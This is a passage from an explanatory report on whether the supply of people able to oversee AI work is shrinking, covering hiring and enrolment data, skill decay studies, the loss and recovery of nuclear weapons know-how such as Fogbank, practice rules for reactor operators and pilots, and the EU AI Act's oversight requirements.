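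The clearest contrary finding is from Canada. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI explains the fall in youth hiring there, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that a weak job market explains at least a large part of the fall. A weak job market can interrupt training, as AI can, but it usually recovers.

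Students have responded more sharply than employers, at least in computing. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. These figures imply an undergraduate fall of about 7% in the first year, so the decline is speeding up. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly, so students are not turning away from university in general.

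Press reports attribute the drop in computing students to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. If they are right, the drop is close to the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues predicted. But computing had until recently been one of the fastest-growing subjects, and some of those who left may have chosen it for the jobs, with little interest in the work. Graduate programmes also depend heavily on foreign students, whose numbers can change for reasons unrelated to AI. The students who stayed away would mostly have graduated between 2028 and 2030, so any shortage of experienced engineers would appear well after that.

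### More work for each checker

A shortage can develop even if no expertise is lost, because the amount of work to check is growing. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice the monthly number of two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, describing the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) as a stopgap response to AI. October's total still rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Few researchers write more than two papers a month, so the cap probably could not have reduced the total much.

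Conferences judge papers, while the server's moderators only screen them, and conference records show a shortage of senior researchers to do this work. Gan and Gan compared the 2024 and 2025 rounds of ICLR, a leading AI conference. Submissions rose by 59.8%. The number of reviewers more than doubled because the conference began to require authors to review. But the number of area chairs, the more senior researchers who weigh conflicting reports and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

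A conference can quickly add reviewers by requiring people to serve, but experienced reviewers take longer to develop. The number of reviewers also doesn't measure how well they review. Some of the newcomers may be excellent, and others may have few qualifications beyond having submitted a paper. The growth in submissions reflects the popularity of AI research as well as AI's help in writing papers, and the figures cover only one year.

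Each overseer's load can be written as

load = volume × share that needs a person ÷ number of capable people

If the volume of AI output to check doubled while the number of people able to check it fell by 10%, each person would have about 2.2 times as much to check. Most of that increase comes from the volume, since each person's load would double even if nobody left. To return the load to its old level, automated checks would have to cut the share of output that needs a person from 100% to 45%.

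### Who counts as able to oversee AI?

The number of AI safety specialists has been growing. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, up from about 400 in 2022, or growth of roughly 40% a year. About 600 of them did technical research and 500 did policy and other non-technical work. McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The estimate is more than a year old, and this method can easily miss people in universities or in companies that use other names for the work.

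It would also miss most of the people this worry is about. A radiologist who audits a hospital's AI system is overseeing AI but does not work in AI safety. A safety researcher may know a lot about how models deceive users but nothing about brain scans. The number of people who understand AI models could keep rising even as fewer people understand the work that AI does.

Employment and enrolment figures count people who might one day oversee AI. Many young workers in occupations exposed to AI were never likely to become overseers, and a computing graduate needs years of practice before she can judge the design of a large program. Reviewer lists are a more direct measure because they count people who already check something, but being assigned to review work doesn't show that someone is able to do it.

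A direct count of the people able to oversee AI would require testing them. Researchers could give a random sample of a whole profession the kind of test that Gan and Gan propose for organisations, with planted errors and no automated checks. Repeating the test every few years, on people with the same length of experience, would show whether newer cohorts were weaker. Multiplying the share who passed by the size of the profession would estimate the supply. That estimate could depend on the skill tested, since a profession might have plenty of people who can find a wrong dose but almost nobody who can tell that an AI system was trained on data from unsuitable patients.

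### What could keep the supply up

If people who can check AI become scarce, they should earn more, and higher pay should attract learners. Catalini and colleagues build this into their model, where checking and routine work are complements:

effective labour = (checking)^(1−α) × (routine work)^α

If α is one half, doubling the routine work that people and AI do raises the value of an extra hour of checking by about 41%. Experience also makes each hour of checking worth more, so employers should be prepared to pay for experience.

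Higher pay is slow to attract new experts, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the change so far has been mainly in employment, not base pay, so a student choosing a degree may see fewer junior jobs and no clear reward for advancing beyond them. Once senior pay rises, training someone to that level may take another ten years. The novices in Ide's model also know that expertise will be valuable and want to learn from the best experts, but they cannot pay for a position that automation has removed.

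AI also makes studying easier. A beginner without an experienced colleague can ask an assistant why a contract contains a particular clause whenever she likes. Ide suggests that AI might pass on some tacit knowledge by showing novices a broad range of examples and guiding them as they work. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to help people discover their talents and master a field faster. Whether people take these opportunities depends on their reasons for learning, which easy answers can weaken.

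Fewer overseers may also be enough, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where experts had to check only the statement. If better tools halve the share of work that needs a person, the total volume can double without adding to the work people must do.

But these forces partly work against each other. If the world needs fewer overseers, their pay will rise less, and students will have less reason to spend ten years becoming one. A profession could then have enough people for ordinary years but too few for a bad one.

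### What a small pool of overseers would change

When checkers are scarce, organisations have to choose what to leave unchecked. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, the amount of harmful AI work that slips through is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − v) × L

where L is the amount of work AI does, v is the share that people can afford to verify, and τ is how closely the AI's work matches what people want. Suppose τ is 0.95. If people can verify 80% of the work, 1% of it is harmful and gets through. If they can verify only 60%, the figure is 2%, and if AI also does twice as much work, the total harm is four times what it was. The model assumes that verification catches every fault and that unverified work is no worse than the rest. People who choose what to check would try to start with the most dangerous work, which would reduce the harm.

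A legal requirement for competent overseers does not create them. Gan and Gan note that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not specify how those people stay competent when AI does the routine work. An organisation that cannot find such people may delay its system or appoint someone who meets the requirement only on paper, which is cheaper and harder for an outsider to detect.

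Public agencies would probably feel a shortage before AI companies did. The companies can usually pay more, and they offer researchers the newest models and the computing power to study them. Private companies also tend to accumulate the knowledge of how AI systems fail. When experts correct a system's mistakes, their judgement becomes training data that belongs to the company, an effect called the codifier's curse, and outsiders do not see the unusual cases they could have learned from.

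If a company tells a regulator that its model passed a safety test in 99% of cases, someone at the agency has to know to ask how many test runs the company discarded. She also needs the right to see the records, because otherwise she has only the company's summary. The records run to millions of lines, which the agency can't interpret without an expert on its staff.

A regulator without its own experts could hire them from AI companies, pay outside auditors or accept the companies' own tests. People who have built AI systems may ask better questions than anyone else. But if most of them trained at the same few firms, they may overlook the same faults, and some may hope to return to their old employers. Adding more of these reviewers would help little if their errors overlap as much as those of Kohli's AI judges did. Nobody has measured that overlap among people who trained at the same AI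 companies.

The total number of capable people is therefore only part of what matters to a regulator, because the number who are independent of the companies they are supposed to check could fall even as the total keeps rising.

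## Can lost expertise be rebuilt, and what keeps it alive?

A regulator that loses its experts to AI companies can hire others with the same skills, if there are any. If a skill has faded everywhere, somebody has to relearn it, which is easiest for a person who once had it and hardest in a field where nobody still has it.

### What one person forgets and relearns

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies of forgetting. In a typical study, researchers trained people to do a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. The table gives the average change between the two tests, in standard deviations.

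| Time without practice | Average change | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | About 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | 3 |

After more than a year, the average person scored lower than about 90% of people had scored just after training. But people tested after one to three months had lost less than people tested within a week, probably because each row of the table draws on different studies of different tasks. The table is good evidence that people lose much of a newly trained skill, but it can't reliably show how fast.

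*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement, gives a better estimate of how fast skills fade. Without practice, people lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

Skill loss also depends on the kind of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. An overseer who is out of practice may therefore miss more errors while working nearly as fast as before, and a manager who tracks only speed would notice little decline.

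The average loss was 0.94 when the second test took place in the same setting as the first, which was usually the case, and 2.07 when the setting changed. The larger figure is based on only four results, but it is worrying for oversight, because people most need their unaided skill when something unusual has happened, and those conditions will seldom resemble the setting they trained in.

These numbers probably overstate how much skill a veteran would lose. Laboratory experiments supplied 88% of the results, and most participants had only just learned the task. A radiologist with 20 years of experience has kept practising long after she could first read a scan correctly, which psychologists call overlearning. Earlier research had found that overlearning slows forgetting, but Arthur and colleagues had too little data to say by how much.

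People also tend to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten much of them, and found that he needed less time to learn them again. Memorising syllables is very different from reading brain scans, but researchers who study practical skills have to allow for the same effect. The 2025 review warns them to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the retest, which would hardly matter if relearning were slow.

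The Anthropic engineer who said their skills were "atrophying" but expected them to come back may therefore be right. However, Gan and Gan found nothing in the evidence they reviewed that establishes how long training takes to restore people's ability to find errors once automation has weakened it.

None of this helps a junior who has always had AI do the work. She must start from the beginning, because a refresher course for lapsed experts will rely on knowledge she never had. The number of people like her grows with time, so refresher courses will suit fewer people each year. If careers last 30 years and a profession stops teaching a skill today, in ten years a third of its members will never have had the skill, and in 30 years none will have had it.

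### How much skill an organisation needs in reserve

An organisation that plans to retrain its staff after its AI fails has to cope until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan work out how much skill it needs to do so, measured as what trained people add to d′², the error-detection scale used earlier.

Suppose a hospital must always be able to read brain scans without AI, and call the skill this takes 1. Staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the AI fails first helps four periods later. The hospital must therefore get through the current period and the next three with the skill it already has. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it meets the requirement only in the first period. To have 1 left in the fourth, it must start with

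1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

This is about 37% more than it needs on the day the AI fails. In general, the starting stock is

requirement / q^(L−1)

where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training helps. The reserve grows quickly as training gets longer. If new training took ten periods to help, the hospital would have to start with 1/0.9⁹, or about 2.58.

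Gan and Gan chose the 10% and the four periods only as an illustration. The hospital may need a smaller reserve if trainees who started last year qualify in time, if it can borrow radiologists from elsewhere, or if reading scans by hand during the failure keeps the staff in practice.

Whether an organisation trains in time also depends on how long failures usually last. In one version of their model, the AI checker is unavailable a fifth of the time and failures are independent of each other. A first unit of human skill is then worth 2.46, in the model's units, whether or not the checker is working. If failures tend to persist, the same unit is worth 4.38 during a failure but only 1.98 while the checker works. Long failures therefore weaken the incentive to train while the checker works, even though only training done by then can help when a failure starts.

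Training also needs teachers. In MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, American nuclear weapons designers explain that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, mostly by working with senior colleagues. One of them estimated that the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Suppose such a group shrank to five. Money could attract more apprentices, but it could not quickly produce more people to teach them. If each designer trained one apprentice at a time over ten years, and every apprentice then did the same, there would be ten designers after ten years, 20 after 20 and 40 after 30, even if none of the original five retired.

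### Copying the atomic bomb

If a field has no teachers left, newcomers can learn it only from records. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that even the ability to build an atomic bomb could be lost this way. The physics would survive in textbooks, but designers also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. If they stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, that knowledge would die with them, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention.

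The designers they interviewed gave examples of such knowledge. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Computer programs of up to a million lines left out some of the physics, so designers needed experience to know when to trust them. Factories also asked designers to judge whether nicks or scratches on parts mattered. At one laboratory, designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system.

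The Soviet Union tested how far documents alone could take a capable team. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. They had some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full support, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. They had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and had most trouble with engineering, such as casting large blocks of explosive without flaws. British scientists had worked on the American bomb in person, but their attempt to copy it also took longer than the original project, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

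Missing know-how was only one cause of the delay. The Soviet Union was also building a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war. The designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, because some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie acknowledges this motive, and adds that the first test by each later nuclear power seems to have succeeded. These governments recreated the skill slowly but reliably, at enormous expense.

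Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, is a purer test of how much expertise documents can pass on, because it didn't have to build an industry. When it opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had ever designed a bomb. Its first two tests fizzled, and the third produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. The comparison is still imperfect, because Livermore had deliberately tried new designs.

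### Fogbank

These teams were trying to acquire a skill that was new to them, without much help from the people who had it. The United States, by contrast, lost the ability to make a secret material code-named Fogbank.

Fogbank is a component of the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on submarines. American factories made it in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, planned to make more Fogbank for refurbishing old W76s. Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency had by then lost the knowledge of how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, almost everyone who understood it had retired or left, and the only original facility remaining was a small pilot plant.

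The agency allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant. The plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 engineers discovered problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the programme's cost: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby. That was about 2% of the total estimated at the time.

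The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article in a Los Alamos journal, describes what went wrong. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, which were good enough to make something very like Fogbank but didn't show which of its properties mattered. The new plant made a purer material than the old one had, but the warhead needed the impurity, so staff had to change the process until the new material was as impure as the old.

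GAO blamed the delay mostly on management. The agency had a sensible plan for reducing the risk, but it opened the plant late, made too little use of the pilot plant and put off work on a substitute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise suggests that poor planning contributed at least as much to the trouble as a lack of trained people. If so, a better-run programme might have recovered the skill on schedule, and the case is less alarming than people usually suggest.

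But the bad management included overconfidence about the lost skill. In 2000 the agency had dropped the idea of using a substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was sure it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

The engineers could test each batch, so they knew that they had failed. Reviewers who can no longer recognise a certain kind of error have no comparable test to alert them. A profession might therefore be able to recover a lost skill in two or three years but take much longer to notice the loss.

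### Could records and AI make recovery easier?

Some organisations have kept better records. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of the plant's data, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings, now in a vault in Denver. Anyone restarting that work would have far more to start from than the people who remade Fogbank. They would still have to fill gaps, since MacKenzie's sources say that documentation was never exact enough to reproduce a weapon and that factory workers learned to make up for what it left out.

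New tools can also make a lost skill unnecessary. When the agency first considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000, computer models were too crude to show that the substitute would work the same way. By 2007 the models had improved enough for Los Alamos to plan to certify a substitute.

AI could help people recover skills in both ways, by searching an old archive and explaining what it finds, or by solving the problem by another route. And when AI has taken over a job, the ability to do it still exists in the AI system, whereas the ability to make Fogbank had been lost. The system can show a learner how it writes a program as many times as she likes, explain each step and set exercises. Nobody who tried to recreate a lost craft in the past had such a teacher, so the historical cases may make recovery look harder than it would be now.

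This advantage is smaller for oversight than for other work. An overseer has to find AI's errors, and an AI teacher with the same blind spots can't point them out. She would have to learn about them from other sources, such as records of patient outcomes or work that experts did before AI arrived. An organisation that expects to need this material should keep it while its experts can still explain it.

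Recovery also requires people who want to learn. In the model of knowledge collapse by Acemoglu and colleagues, a society that falls below the tipping point does not recover even if it gives up AI, because too few people find learning worthwhile. The nuclear programmes did not face that problem, since governments paid for the learning. A government could do the same for other essential skills, but it would have to know which ones they are.

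### Rules that require practice

Keeping a skill is usually easier than rebuilding it, and some industries require people to keep theirs. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming normal work. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

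The 40 hours are much less than an operator's original training, so regulators evidently expect a lapsed operator to recover quickly. That fits the research on relearning, but the rule doesn't show how quickly operators actually recover.

American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the past 90 days. According to the 2025 review of physical skills, people lose about 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy per month without practice, or about 0.24 in three months. If pilots forget at a similar rate, the 90-day rule requires them to fly again while the loss is still small.

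But the pilots' rule covers only takeoffs and landings. A pilot can satisfy it and leave the rest of the flight to the autopilot, so three ordinary landings do little to preserve the ability to diagnose a strange instrument reading. The reactor rule has a similar weakness, because an operator could spend 56 hours watching an automated plant in which nothing goes wrong. The yearly test and the emergency exercises partly make up for this.

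Encouraging practice without recording it doesn't achieve much either. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency had no process for making sure that pilots kept up their manual skills and little ability to find out how often they flew by hand, so it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice or whether the advice had worked. A software company that asks its engineers to write some code without AI will have the same problem unless it checks that they do.

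Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to people who check AI's work. Each reviewer would have to check a minimum amount of work and take regular tests without AI. Anyone who fell below the minimum would work under supervision for a while. The minimum would be based on how many errors the organisation must be able to catch without AI, rather than set at a fixed number of hours. These rules would slow work down, and an organisation under pressure from competitors might abandon them unless its rivals had to follow them too.

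It is also unclear how much unaided work is enough. The Polish endoscopists continued to examine patients without AI on some days, but their unaided detection fell. The Japanese doctors who had AI in only half their rooms showed no decline in three years. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so they don't show what the minimum should be.

### Tests without AI, planted errors and hints

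An exam without AI can show that someone never learned a skill, which may not be apparent from their everyday work. It also gives students a reason to practise without AI. But people can revise for an exam they know is coming and then forget much of what they revised. A familiar format may also make them look more skilled than they are, if Arthur and colleagues are right that people retain skills much better when tested in the setting where they learned them.

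Finding planted errors is closer to the real task. An organisation puts known faults into work it has otherwise checked, then records how many its reviewers find and how much good work they wrongly flag. Software testers have long planted faults in programs, and reactor operators face simulated emergencies for much the same purpose.

Such a test needs many cases. For the earlier example of a reviewer who catches half of all errors (a d′ of 1.645), Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean items would measure her d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to show that she falls far short of catching 90% of errors, but not to detect a 15% loss of skill since the last test. At ten minutes per item, the test would take more than 33 hours. Organisations can therefore use planted errors to find out whether a reviewer is good enough, but to detect a gradual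 decline they would have to combine many reviewers' results or wait longer between tests.

Simulation might provide practice where real work no longer does. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. They caution that designed exercises may not include all the cases people meet in routine work. For example, a simulation includes only the illnesses its designer chose, so trainees may not get practice with the unexpected ones that real patients sometimes have.

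AI tools could also leave more of the work to their users. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial prevented most of the harm that ordinary ChatGPT did to pupils' exam results. It is the only measure discussed here that researchers have tested in a randomised trial to see whether it prevents AI from reducing learning. But the trial covered only four mathematics lessons, so it does not show whether a hint-giving assistant would preserve a surgeon's or an engineer's skills for ten years, or whether professionals with deadlines would put up with one.

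The case for minimum practice, exams and planted errors is weaker, because it comes from older kinds of automation and from studies comparing people who happened to practise more or less. Nobody has randomly assigned people who work with AI to follow such measures or not, then tested both groups without AI. Employers need not wait for that evidence where the stakes are high, since a few hours of unaided work a month would cost a hospital or a power company little. But they should not assume the measures work until they have tested their own staff.

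### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with people's competence. Article 4 covers AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. Articles 14 and 26 cover the oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device.

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires | When it applies |
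|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively and stay aware of automation bias | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

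The later dates come from an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the 2027 date covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the 2028 date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It will therefore be more than a year and a half before the rules on who may oversee a hospital's scan-reading AI apply.

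The amendment also weakened Article 4. The original text required organisations to do their best to ensure their staff knew enough about AI, according to the copy reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX. Organisations must now take measures that support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that every person reaches a certain level, according to KI-Campus's *EU AI Act* (2026). National authorities were due to have the power to enforce the article from 2 August 2026, according to Tarry Singh's *Europe's AI literacy deadline* (2026).

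Even a strict literacy rule would leave most of the problem unsolved, because AI literacy is knowledge about AI. A radiologist could complete an excellent course on how diagnostic models fail while her ability to read scans declined.

Article 26 comes closer, since the competence an overseer needs should include knowledge of the work itself. But the Act does not specify how overseers should maintain that competence, and Gan and Gan add that it does not specify how to verify that they could cope without the AI. It requires no minimum amount of practice and no test without AI. A hospital could appoint a competent radiologist in 2028, have her approve AI reports for five years, and never find out whether she could still read a scan alone.

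Organisations will probably try to prove compliance with documents. Paul, Weiss advises businesses to record their steps on AI literacy and to keep training records. Such records show that people attended a course, but an employer with complete records could still have staff who cannot find a planted error.

Lawmakers had no accepted standard to adopt. Gaube and colleagues list who is qualified to oversee AI among the questions researchers still have to answer. A single rule like the one for reactor operators could not cover everything from recruitment to medicine, because the work and the consequences of an error differ too much. Professional bodies are better placed to decide how much practice their members need. Those that already re-examine their members could add an exam section with planted errors, to be completed without AI, well before August 2028.
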